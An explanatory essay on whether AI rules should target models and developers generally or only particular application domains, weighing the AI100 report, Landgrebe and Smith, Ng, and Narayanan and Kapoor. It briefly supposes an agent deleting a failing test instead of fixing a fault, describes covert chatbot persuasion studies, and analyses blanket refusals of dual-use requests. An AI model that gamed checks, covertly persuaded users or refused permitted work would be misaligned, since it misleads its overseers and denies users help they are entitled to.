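# Should limits apply to machine intelligence in general, or only to its uses in particular domains?

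## What the question is and the terms it turns on

Some rules for artificial intelligence (AI) apply to AI systems, or to the companies that build them, however the systems are used. Others apply only to uses of AI in a particular field, such as medicine, credit or aviation. The dispute is over whether rules of the second kind are enough on their own.

A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to produce text in reply to a request. The same model can write a bedtime story for a parent, help a bank decide whether to give a customer a loan, and search software for flaws that would let an intruder in. The story carries little risk. The loan decision may break the law if the model treats applicants of one race worse than others, and bank regulators already have rules about that. The search for flaws helps the software's owner repair them, but it helps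 an intruder just as much, and the software may run in a hospital, a bank or a power station.

A legislator who wants to prevent the break-in without losing the story has to choose a regulatory target, the thing a rule attaches to. The target could be the model, the company that trained it, the bank's lending product, or the act of breaking into a computer. A general constraint limits building, training, holding or releasing AI systems, whatever people use them for. A domain constraint applies only when someone uses AI for a particular purpose or in a particular application domain, meaning a field with its own harms and usually its own regulator.

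### Why computers are general in purpose

A problem is computable if a computer could solve it by following a step-by-step procedure. Long division is computable because each step applies a fixed rule about digits, and a child who applies the rules correctly gets the answer without knowing why they work. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing made the idea exact by describing an imaginary machine. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. A typical rule is that if the machine is in state A and reads a 0, it writes a 1, moves one square to the right and goes into state B. A function is computable in Turing's sense if some table of rules makes the machine produce the right output for every input and then stop.

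Each table makes a different machine, but Turing showed that one fixed machine, U, can simulate any of them. A table is finite, so anyone can write it as a string of symbols on a tape. U reads this description of a machine M, written ⟨M⟩, followed by an input x. It then repeatedly looks up the rule M would apply next and carries it out on a copy of M's tape. U gives M's answer whenever M has one and runs forever if M does, so U(⟨M⟩, x) = M(x). U is called a universal machine, and ⟨M⟩ is its program. A laptop is a universal machine with finite memory, so the same chip can score loans or play chess, depending on the program it runs.

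A universal machine can run any program, given enough time and memory, but it still needs the program. For about eighty years after Turing's paper, nobody had a program that could both write a decent story and assess a loan. Some yes-or-no questions are also undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly for every input. These include some questions about what other programs will do.

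Lawmakers have long forbidden particular acts involving computers, such as fraud or unauthorised entry, but have mostly not restricted general-purpose computers themselves. Export controls on powerful computers are one exception. People who want only domain constraints can fairly ask why a general-purpose AI model should be treated differently. The usual reply is that a computer cannot find a software flaw until somebody writes a program to do so, whereas the model already has that skill when it is released.

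### Models, systems, applications and uses

In this report, machine intelligence means a computer program's ability to do tasks that require intelligence when people do them. The definition does not require consciousness or desires. A chess program and a program that reads X-rays both have some machine intelligence.

Most current AI relies on a model, which is a very large set of numbers together with the program that uses them to turn an input into an output. In training, a computer adjusts the numbers over many examples until the outputs improve. A system is the model plus whatever its builders add to it, such as standing instructions, filters, a memory or web access. An application is a system that someone sets up for a purpose and offers to users, like a story app or a lender's scoring tool. A use is what one person does with an application on one occasion. The same model can underlie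 thousands of applications, whose makers may never tell the model's developer what they are doing, and a single application can have both honest and dishonest users.

Until recently most models were task-specific, meaning that their developers built and trained them for a single defined task, such as scoring loan applications. People can adapt a general-purpose model to many tasks, often just by asking in ordinary language. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, which accompanied an international summit on AI safety in 2023, used a definition of this kind. It left out powerful task-specific systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Which models count as frontier models changes as the field advances, so a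 model that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it in 2026.

The UK government held that a model's risks come from its capabilities and how people use it, not from the range of tasks at which it matches human performance. If so, a narrow system with one dangerous skill may deserve more attention than a broad one without it. Breadth does, however, affect how much of a model domain rules can cover. A credit regulator can examine a lender's scoring tool, but the underlying model's other capabilities are outside its remit.

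### Where a limit can fall

Between the start of training and an eventual harm there are six points at which a law can step in:

1. Training. A developer might need a licence, or have to notify the government, before training a model above a compute threshold, which is a set amount of computation.
2. Holding the model. A finished model is a file that others can copy or steal. A rule could demand strong security for it, or forbid possession of certain models altogether.
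3. Release. A rule could require tests before the public gets access, or stop a developer from publishing the model's numbers for anyone to download, a step that nobody can reliably undo.
4. The developer. Entity-based regulation attaches duties to a company because of its size or activity, whichever model it happens to be working on. Regular outside audits are one such duty.
5. The product in a domain. A medical regulator could insist on trials before a hospital buys a diagnostic tool.
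6. The harmful act. Courts can punish the intruder or the discriminating lender, with or without AI in the story.

Limits on training, possessing or releasing a model, and on its developers, are general constraints because they apply before anyone has chosen a use. Limits on products and acts apply only once there is a particular use. A rule on training burdens a parent who wants a bedtime story as well as someone planning a break-in. A law against break-ins doesn't burden the parent, but it applies only after the event and requires a culprit whom a court can reach. If a developer keeps a model for internal work, such a law does nothing until that work does harm.

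The border between early and late points is open to dispute. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a 2026 draft bill in the US Congress that would, for three years, override state bills on the "development" of models but not those on "deployment". Critics replied that the clause could also override some child-safety bills.

### The Stanford panel's statement of 2016

Much of the argument for limiting AI only in particular domains goes back to a paragraph in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). This was the first report from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. It recorded a consensus among the seventeen panel members, chaired by the computer scientist Peter Stone, that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided".

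One of the panel's two reasons was that AI has no clear definition, since "it isn't any one thing". The term covers search, planning, machine learning, robotics and more, and its outer limits are also unclear. American Action Forum's *Understanding calls for regulating artificial intelligence* similarly argues that narrow AI often differs little in practice from other complex programming. A statute about "AI" might therefore cover ordinary software or miss what its drafters meant to regulate.

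The other reason was that risks and considerations differ greatly between domains. For cars and household robots, AI100 saw the main difficulty as making hardware safe and reliable. In healthcare it was smooth interaction with human experts, and in entertainment it was the danger that people would interact less with one another, so a single standard would suit none of these domains well.

The panel did not oppose regulation as such. It expected various industries to need their own rules for software that uses AI, and it wanted governments to hire people who could write them. It also noted a "growing disconnect" between the context-specific way the United States governed AI and the themes that AI technologies share across industries. The study looked only at life in a typical North American city and set military applications aside, so its advice carries less weight for weapons or for harms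 that cross borders.

Both reasons rested on a description of the technology at the time. AI100 found nothing to suggest that a "general purpose" AI existed, and reported that each application took years of research and its own careful construction. When each system belongs to a single domain, the regulator of that domain can examine all of that system.

By 2026 that description no longer held. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired AI100's third panel, said that since 2021 powerful general-purpose tools had gone from speculation to "an everyday reality" (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The panel's main findings include the emergence of risks that once looked like pure science fiction (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The two reasons from 2016 still hold, since people disagree about what counts as AI and an unfair loan is a different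 problem from a car crash, but they now have to apply to models that are not confined to a single domain.

### Claims that people run together

Someone who opposes general constraints may be making either of two claims. The strong claim is that machine intelligence poses no general risk and that any danger comes from particular uses. The modest claim is that it may well pose a general risk, but that general constraints are a poor remedy because they are too burdensome, restrict the wrong things or cannot work in practice.

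*Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology that endorses the Stanford panel's statement, moves from a strong argument to two modest ones. The strong argument is that intelligent machines "have no goals or motivations of their own" and so will not turn on people. The modest arguments do not depend on it. One is that international control would be very hard because researchers in many countries already work on AI. The other is that holding the field back would mean lost lives and money, since AI already helps to detect cancer and prevent aircraft collisions.

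The strong one looks doubtful even given the article's own examples. The article warns that driverless cars that learn on the road may observe other drivers ignoring the speed limit and start to speed too. This would be a small case of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, and it could happen without the car having any ambitions. Although the article opposes limits on AI across the board, it recommends preventing such problems with a safeguard that spans domains: separate oversight programs, called "AI Guardians", for many if not all smart technologies.

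The same article supports a pause on autonomous weapons, which is a domain constraint, but this constraint is also hard to define. All software that uses algorithms has some autonomy, and many weapons contain such software, so the line between a permitted weapon and a forbidden one is "exceedingly difficult to draw". The article therefore distinguishes three levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person must order each use of force; at the next, a person can override the machine; and at the highest, the machine acts with no human input. A ban might at least cover the highest level. Vagueness is thus an objection to some domain constraints too, though drafters can sometimes avoid the problem by regulating only the clear cases.

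Different evidence bears on each claim. The strong claim is about machines, so the behaviour of actual systems can count for or against it. Expert opinion has become less favourable to it. Phillips (2026) reports in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* that a UN scientific panel warned in July 2026 that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and the methods for managing risk may lead to catastrophic outcomes. That warning is a judgement about the future, however, and has no bearing on the modest claim. The modest claim depends on whether legislators can write a general rule that works and prevents more harm than it causes. Part of that calculation is marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to what people could already do without it. If a thief could find the same flaw with older tools, limiting the new model adds little safety.

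A second confusion is between the claim that domain constraints are needed and the claim that only domain constraints are needed. Almost everyone accepts the first, including people who want strict limits on frontier models. In 2016 AI100 cited the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration for drones and the Securities and Exchange Commission for automated trading, and it listed fair lending and systems that interact with children among the matters that existing policy covered. Regulating models does not require abolishing any of this. The second claim is much stronger, because it means that once every domain has good rules, no serious risk remains for a general constraint to reduce. A long list of successful domain rules supports the first claim but does not settle the second.

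The AI100 panel discussed a similar problem. It observed that programmers often assemble software from library components, which are ready-made parts that come from several suppliers and are "relatively application-independent". The panel thought it neither feasible nor desirable to hold every maker of such parts to the standards of the most critical uses, but it also thought it unwise to allow the parts into safety-critical products without any regulation. It offered no rule for choosing between the two approaches, saying only that regulators would need more expertise. A general-purpose model is a component of this kind, and is far more capable than any the panel had to consider.

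## The view that computable intelligence is too limited to pose a general risk

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue that computers can never become intelligent enough to pose a general risk. They hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is impossible for mathematical reasons. If they are right, the claim that machine intelligence poses no general risk is easy to defend. They expect AI to bring many benefits, and object only to the idea that it could come to think, want things or take over.

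### The argument, premise by premise

A computer can only carry out algorithms, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that every algorithm implements a mathematical model. A weather forecasting program solves equations for air pressure, temperature and wind. A large language model is also an enormous equation, though no person wrote it down. If nobody can obtain an adequate model of something, no program will reproduce its behaviour, however fast the computer is.

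Human intelligence, they continue, is the product of a complex system: a human body in its natural and social surroundings. The weather and the stock market are other familiar examples of complex systems. They contrast these with logic systems, including most engineered devices, whose behaviour can be captured in explicit equations. In a review of the book for Philosophie.ch, the philosopher Jonathan Simon lists the seven features it uses to identify a complex system. The system's parts and boundaries change over time, and different parts do different jobs. Several basic physical forces act at once. An energy supply keeps the system from settling into equilibrium. The line between the system and its surroundings keeps moving, and small differences at the start can grow into large ones. The remaining feature, non-ergodicity, is explained below.

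The crucial premise is that nobody can adequately model a complex system as a whole. By the book's definition, which Simon (2024) quotes in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, a model is adequate if its errors make no difference to its makers' purpose. Partial models are possible. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a computer's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which imitates the actual weather only in part. They conclude that no program will ever have general intelligence.

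The conclusion also depends on the premise that the only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human brain in software. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, notes that the book includes this premise but thinks it needs much more defence. A chess program, for example, beats people without emulating a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, gave an earlier version of the argument that concerned only conversation. It runs as follows:

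1. There can be no mathematical model of the kind of behaviour that occurs in human dialogue.
2. So there can be no computer program that implements such a model.
3. A machine must be able to emulate human dialogue to count as an AGI.
4. So there can be no AGI.

They gave three reasons for the opening premise. What a speaker says next depends on the whole conversation, not only the last remark, so the usual simplifying assumptions of probability theory fail. Conversations vary as much as human culture does, so no collection of examples could be large enough. Much of what people mean is implicit, so a record of their words leaves it out. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, repeats an example from the book: the right length for a pause depends on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, and on whether one of them has just looked at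 a phone.

In 2019 the record of chatbots seemed to support them. They wrote that half a century of work, from the ELIZA program of the 1960s to Siri and Alexa, had produced nothing close to human dialogue. But they accepted that machines might master dialogue in highly restricted contexts and be useful there.

### Averages over time and averages over cases

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, put the idea of ergodicity at the centre of their case. Suppose a quantity X changes over time. One can follow a single case for a long time and take the average, or one can take the average over many cases at once. The process is ergodic if the two averages agree in the long run:

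lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average over time and E[X] is the average over cases. Their everyday example is an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere. Following one molecule for long enough gives the same distribution of positions as looking at all the molecules at once.

They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so wealth averaged over all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, which is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round. A typical player therefore loses about 5% a round.

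A player who starts with $100 has four equally likely results after two rounds: $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, although three of the four are losses. After a hundred rounds the average is about $13,150, while a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has about 52 cents. A few very lucky players hold nearly all the money, so someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge what would happen to any one player.

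The same worry applies to machine learning. Suppose a lender trains a scoring tool on n past loans. Training reduces the average error on those loans,

R̂ = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ describes an applicant, yᵢ records whether the applicant repaid, f(xᵢ) is the tool's prediction and ℓ measures how wrong it was. The lender cares about the error on future loans, and R̂ is a reliable guide to it only if future applicants resemble past ones in the statistical sense, meaning that both come from the same distribution. After a recession they may not.

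Landgrebe (2022), in *Certifiable AI*, describes a failure of this sort in an image classifier that had learned to recognise horses from notes printed on the pictures. When researchers put the same notes on pictures of cars, it classified the cars as horses. Landgrebe and Smith believe that people and their surroundings likewise keep producing situations outside any earlier sample, so low error in training never guarantees good performance later.

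This reasoning has two gaps. First, the gamble is non-ergodic yet easy to model, since a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith accept that it is much simpler than a real complex system, which in their view lacks recurrent patterns. But then it is the lack of patterns that makes a system hard to model, and non-ergodicity alone does not show that patterns are lacking. Second, the lack of a guarantee that a model will work does not mean it must fail. A scoring tool without a guarantee may perform well or badly in a recession, and the lender has to test it to find out.

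### Their answers to three objections

Supporters of AGI often appeal to the universal approximation theorem, a result about neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K, and any margin of error ε, however small, some network with a single hidden layer computes a function g such that |f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what that person does, then some network can approximate it to within any margin of error.

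Landgrebe and Smith accept the universal approximation theorem but deny that it shows neural networks can reproduce intelligent behaviour. They are clearly right that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, not that training on a finite amount of data will find it. The theorem also covers only a fixed function on a bounded region, and they think intelligent behaviour has no fixed function behind it and no fixed range of situations. Simon replies that they sometimes treat the theorem as a limit on neural networks, when it actually shows how widely useful these networks can be.

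The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle supports a deeper objection. In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate every finite physical system, and argued that it would have to be a quantum computer. The brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle holds, a suitable computer could do whatever the brain does.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists. They object that nobody will ever know the equations for the brain's behaviour, not that the behaviour would be uncomputable if somebody did. A simulation would need H and the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. They add that the principle is a conjecture and that even a perfect simulation would follow only one possible history, so it could not predict an open world.

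The practical obstacle rules out copying a brain particle by particle for the foreseeable future. The remark about a single history is less convincing, because every person also lives through only one history, and people are intelligent without being able to predict the world.

The third objection is that AI models have scored higher each year on benchmarks, the standard tests of their abilities. Landgrebe and Smith reply that many of these scores mean little. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of software repair. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model had not consistently solved, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, a sign that the answers had been in their training data. When a harder test using non-public code came out in 2025,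 leading models scored about 23% on it, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

Answers in the training data make a model look better than it is, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes a model look worse. Landgrebe and Smith conclude from the audit that a broken test shows neither that a capability is present nor that it is absent.

### What the critics reply

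Rapaport thinks the argument confuses two claims: that no known mathematics can model complex systems, and that no possible mathematics could. The evidence in Landgrebe and Smith's book supports the first claim, and they often word it that way, with phrases such as "any known type of mathematical model". But their conclusion that AGI is impossible requires the second. They compare their result to the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, but Rapaport points out that they offer no proof of that kind. Instead, they cite great physicists who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics would never come.

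Rapaport also complains that Landgrebe and Smith set the standard too high. They ask for self-driving cars with the reliability of mathematical proof, whereas most people would settle for cars that have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. People manage with incomplete knowledge, so perhaps machines can too. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

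This is slightly unfair to them, because their definition of an adequate model already allows for error. But if that definition makes adequacy depend on the purpose, they have to show for each purpose that no model is adequate. A model that is very bad at looking after children in a playground may still be adequate for finding a flaw in a bank's software.

Simon makes a similar point about Landgrebe and Smith's claim that people cope with complex systems all the time and that no computer model could. People cope without predicting these systems accurately. Nobody knows whether it will rain at three o'clock a month from now, so a traveller packs both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the market. A program with rough models might get by in the same way, and a stricter standard of coping that required mastery would rule out people too.

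He also distinguishes copying a particular brain from building something of the same general type. Meteorologists cannot say exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves as real ones do. Likewise, an AGI would need human-level intelligence but would not have to match any actual person's choices. Simon compares this to a 1980s drum machine, which musicians used to make music even though it could not reproduce the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing.

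The critics show that Landgrebe and Smith have not proved AGI impossible, but, as Simon acknowledges, their arguments do not show that it is possible. That question depends on evidence about what machines can do.

### Proofs and persuasion in 2026

Some of that evidence appeared at almost the same time as Landgrebe and Smith's latest paper, dated October 9, 2026. Three days earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reported that the company withdrew the three over a sign error. Later that month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that a certain logic puzzle takes exponentially longer to solve as it grows. OpenAI also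 refuted it. An internal Anthropic model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm with no human input.

Landgrebe and Smith could accept all these results. Mathematics fits their category of logic systems better than almost anything else people do, because the rules of proof are explicit and do not change during a proof. A machine's ability to prove theorems does not show that it can comfort a friend or deal with a heckler.

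Landgrebe and Smith make another prediction that is harder to reconcile with the proofs. They expect better tests to show that machines cannot cope with sequences of words or symbols absent from their training material. The solution to an open problem is absent from that material, because nobody has written it yet. They might reply that the model only recombined steps that were already there, but most human proofs are also new combinations of known steps, so this defence would no longer distinguish machines from mathematicians. The refuted hypothesis also gives some support to Rapaport's warning about authority, since many experts had built on it for years.

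Persuasion is a more direct test of the 2019 argument, because it takes place in dialogue. A good persuader has to notice what the other person cares about, answer unscripted objections and judge when to stop pressing. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

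Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested chatbot persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people, described in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A single openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot moved opinion on an economic policy by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of using a chatbot that covertly argued against people's views whenever the subject came up moved opinion by the equivalent of only 1 point.

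These results do not refute the syllogism outright. Landgrebe and Smith said that no machine could master dialogue "in its full generality", and a conversation about a donation has a fairly narrow purpose, so they can keep the premise by treating persuasion as another restricted context. But the reasons they gave for the premise, such as the endless variety of conversations and the importance of what speakers leave unsaid, apply to persuasion as well. A machine that persuades better than professionals has overcome these difficulties well enough for that task. Persuasion can also be dangerous even if it counts as a restricted context, because it is useful in elections, fraud, recruitment and sales.

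### From impossibility to policy

The argument does not include the conclusion that domain constraints are enough. Someone who accepts all of it might draw that conclusion, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to Landgrebe and Smith merely because they think AGI is impossible. None of the fourteen chapter titles in the second edition of their *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) mentions regulation. One of the changes they announced for that edition is a case for renaming "AI ethics" the "ethics of human uses of AI".

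Barry Smith told Dormehl (2022), in *Why AI will never rule the world*, that a machine without a will cannot have an evil will, and that without an evil will "there's nothing to be afraid of". He then qualified this by saying that people can reasonably fear machines as they fear guns, because people with evil ends may be in charge of them. However, the comparison does not settle what the law should limit. Guns have no will either, yet many countries restrict who may make, sell or own them, as well as punishing shootings.

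Landgrebe also argues that nobody can explain how a very large model reaches its outputs. As a safeguard, he proposes that developers instead specify, build and test AI systems so that they can be certified for use in technical applications. This is mainly a rule about products. He also lists wider concerns, including mass surveillance and the concentration of power, but says many of these would become critical only if people used the models as widely as their developers hoped. That reservation was reasonable in 2022, but it is much less reassuring in 2026 because the models are now used far more widely.

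The argument that domain constraints suffice because there will be no AGI assumes that only an AGI can do harm across many domains. Two of the writers who discuss the book reject this assumption. Fjelland, a Norwegian philosopher, agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that AGI is impossible, but he questions whether ruling the world requires general intelligence and suggests that some recent politicians are evidence that it doesn't. Rapaport observes that a machine could fail to understand a pun and still take over.

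Fjelland worries most about the loss of human skill. In 1995 the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course between Bermuda and Boston after its satellite-navigation antenna came out of position. The crew trusted the equipment so much that they sailed on for about thirty hours without noticing, and ran onto a sandbank. The equipment had practically no intelligence. People can lose skills in this way in any field that relies on automation, from flying to writing. Still, the regulators responsible for ships or aircraft can address the problem by requiring crews to practise without the equipment.

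A computer worm, which is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, is a harder case for the assumption. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one onto the early internet. According to the federal appeals court decision that upheld his conviction, *United States v. Morris* (1991), the worm had four ways into a computer, including exploiting a flaw in an email program and guessing passwords. Before copying itself to a machine, it checked whether a copy was already running there. Morris feared that administrators would program their machines to reply falsely that one was, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that reply.

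Morris had underestimated how often the worm would check a computer for an existing copy. Copies piled up until machines slowed down or crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. A common estimate is that the worm infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

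The worm could not hold a conversation or learn anything, and it had no will. The case also does not fit Smith's comparison with guns very well. Morris meant to enter computers without permission, but the prosecution did not have to prove that he meant to damage them, and the scale of the damage came largely from his mistake about the copying rate. The assumption that only an AGI could cause harm in several domains at once is therefore false, since a program with no intelligence did so without anyone having planned harm on that scale.

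This does not mean that the authorities should have restricted computers or programs in advance. Morris broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which punished unauthorised access and needed no special rule for hospitals or universities to apply to him. His worm could spread only by the four methods he had given it, so administrators could stop it by closing four openings. A model that can search for new flaws is not limited to a fixed list, and several models broke into real companies' systems during security tests in 2026. Even in 1988, the US government did not leave the response to each sector. Within weeks of the worm, its defence research agency set up a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such emergencies across the internet.

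## The view that safety depends on the application

The case for domain constraints does not need AI to be weak. Someone can expect models to outdo people at most tasks and still think that the law should deal with what people do with them. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Harm happens to particular people in particular circumstances.
2. The same model, and even the same output, can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another.
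3. The model often lacks the information that would tell the two settings apart.
4. So people have to judge safety, and secure it, in the setting where they use the model.

The conclusion depends on the word "often" in the third premise. If a model does have the information, or if an output is harmful in every setting, the argument gives no reason to consider anything beyond the model.

Jeffrey Snover, a software engineer, bases his version of this view on safety engineering. According to the Berkman Klein Center's (2026) summary, he thinks that talk of "AI safety" treats AI as a system when it is only a component of one. His *AI Safety Is a Category Error* starts from STAMP, a design method in which engineers first define a system, its goals and its losses, which are any outcomes that would upset somebody with a stake in the system. On this view, calling a model unsafe is like calling the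 number seven heavier than the number four. That goes too far, because a component can make the systems that use it more dangerous. A brake pad on a shelf hurts nobody, but engineers still test brake pads because a bad one makes every car it goes into more dangerous.

### Motors, blenders and bombs

The best-known comparison comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which he gave to a US Senate forum in late 2023, he separates a technology from its applications. An electric motor is a technology, while a blender or an electric car is an application of it. Ng argues that people can sensibly list benefits and risks only for an application. He thinks AI does for intellectual work what motors do for physical work, so he wants rules for medical devices, lending software and self-driving cars, but not for the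 models inside them.

Ng used the comparison to criticize rules that identify risky models by a compute threshold. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could go into a faulty medical device, a bioweapons laboratory or an armed drone. Likewise, small and large models can both give bad medical advice. Size is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a motor or model is.

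In 2024, Ng used the same comparison in *Blenders Versus Bombs* to oppose SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. He objected that it could make developers liable if someone used their model to cause, say, $500 million of damage. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for guided bombs, he argued, they would close down or sell only motors too weak to be useful, and the public would lose blenders and dialysis machines.

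*Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology* (2024) gives examples of better rules. One is the US Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake product reviews. A model asked to write a review cannot distinguish a customer who wants help with the wording from a spammer who has never seen the product, but the Commission can take action against the spammer. Another is the DEFIANCE Act, then a bill before Congress, which would penalise people who make or distribute pornographic deepfakes of others without consent, whether they used an AI image generator or Microsoft Paint.

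Part of Ng's position does not fit well with the division between technology and applications. He told the Senate that a chatbot company with 100 million users poses much greater risks than a research project with 100, and that transparency requirements should increase with an organisation's reach. Reach is not an application domain, so a duty that begins at 100 million users is closer to entity-based regulation than to a rule for a particular use, such as medical devices.

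The comparison with a motor is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2023, because many AI applications are now agents, which receive a goal and work out the steps themselves. A motor only turns a shaft. The designer of the blender decides everything else, including that the lid must lock before the blades will move, and an engineer who inspects the blender can find out nearly everything about how it will behave. A company that sets up an agent to repair its software, by contrast, may write only a page of instructions. Whether the agent fixes a fault or deletes the test that exposed it depends largely on the model. The company could check this by keeping the instructions and swapping in another model, and if that made the application safer, some of the danger came from the original model.

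In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (2025), Ng finds the phrase "AI safety" as odd as "laptop safety", since the good or harm comes from how a laptop is used. But he grants that makers can build an unsafe aeroplane, one that is likely to have a mishap even with an attentive and skilled pilot. He would say that an aeroplane is a product and a model is not, but anyone can test a model the same way, by asking whether it goes wrong even when a careful and honest person uses it. An agent that ignores its user's instructions fails this test in every application that contains it.

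### The phishing email

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the fullest case for this view in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment.

Suppose the criminal wants to get into a large company. He collects what its employees have posted about themselves online and picks one who has mentioned a project. He asks a language model to write to her about an urgent deadline on that project and suggest that she open a link. The model writes a polite, persuasive email that looks like ordinary office correspondence. He then adds the address of a fake login page, which the model never sees, and uses the password she enters there to take over her account.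 In *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor add that no single step need be malicious. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the steps, and the plan for combining them is in the attacker's own software.

A developer could reliably stop this only by making the model refuse to write persuasive emails at all, which would also stop honest marketing. A little algebra shows when such a refusal is worthwhile. Suppose that a fraction p of the people who make a certain request are malicious, and that the model cannot tell which. Let B be the benefit of helping an honest user and H the extra harm from helping a malicious one. Refusing everybody does more good than harm if

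pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently H/B > (1 − p)/p.

If one such request in 10,000 comes from a criminal and the model lacks the context to tell which, refusing them all is justified only if the harm of helping the criminal is more than 9,999 times the benefit of helping an honest person. That is implausible for an email but may be plausible for advice on making a virus more contagious, because a pandemic could kill millions.

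Narayanan and Kapoor have a different answer for bioweapons. They say the information is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most of what an attacker would ask concerns ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain of never helping. Ng makes a similar point about sport, where ChatGPT can tell a person how to win an Olympic medal but winning one remains very hard. In terms of the inequality, they argue that H is small because advice adds little to what an attacker can already do. This claim about biology and the quality of the advice could become false as models improve, and the argument from missing context would not then support it.

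The third case is disinformation. Even a model that never wrote anything false would be useful to a propagandist, who could ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts on social media had about fifty times the effect of false ones.

One reply is to supply the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that a provider sort the model's output into risk categories, then check whether the user may receive it. The check relies on something hard to fake, such as an affiliation with a research institution or the identity checks that banks carry out. A virologist could then get an answer that an anonymous user could not. Narayanan and Kapoor object to giving a model extensive personal information about its users, because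 thieves might steal it and because good security practice gives each program as little access as possible. A record that a user belongs to a laboratory would reveal much less. But the scheme cannot help once people have downloaded a model and run it themselves, and it would do little about phishing, since almost everyone has a legitimate reason to write emails.

Agents weaken the argument in another way. The phishing example works because the criminal splits up the job and gives the model only the innocent part. If he asks one agent to do everything, the same model reads the employee's posts, writes the email and builds the fake login page, so it has the context to refuse. He can still divide the work between separate sessions, but then he has to do the planning himself and gets less help.

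### Defences outside the model and marginal risk

If the model cannot tell which emails are fraudulent, they have to be caught elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting the main defences "downstream", where attackers use a model's output. Email providers, for example, scan incoming messages and keep lists of dangerous web addresses. In their 2025 essay, they add browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff training. For bioweapons, suppliers can screen orders of biological materials. These measures also work against human attackers, and they do not depend on which model an attacker has used.

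Domain regulators are responsible for only some of these defences. A medical regulator can examine a diagnostic tool, but an email filter protects hospitals, banks and schools, and no single domain's regulator oversees it. Even if defences belong outside the model, it does not follow that domain constraints are enough.

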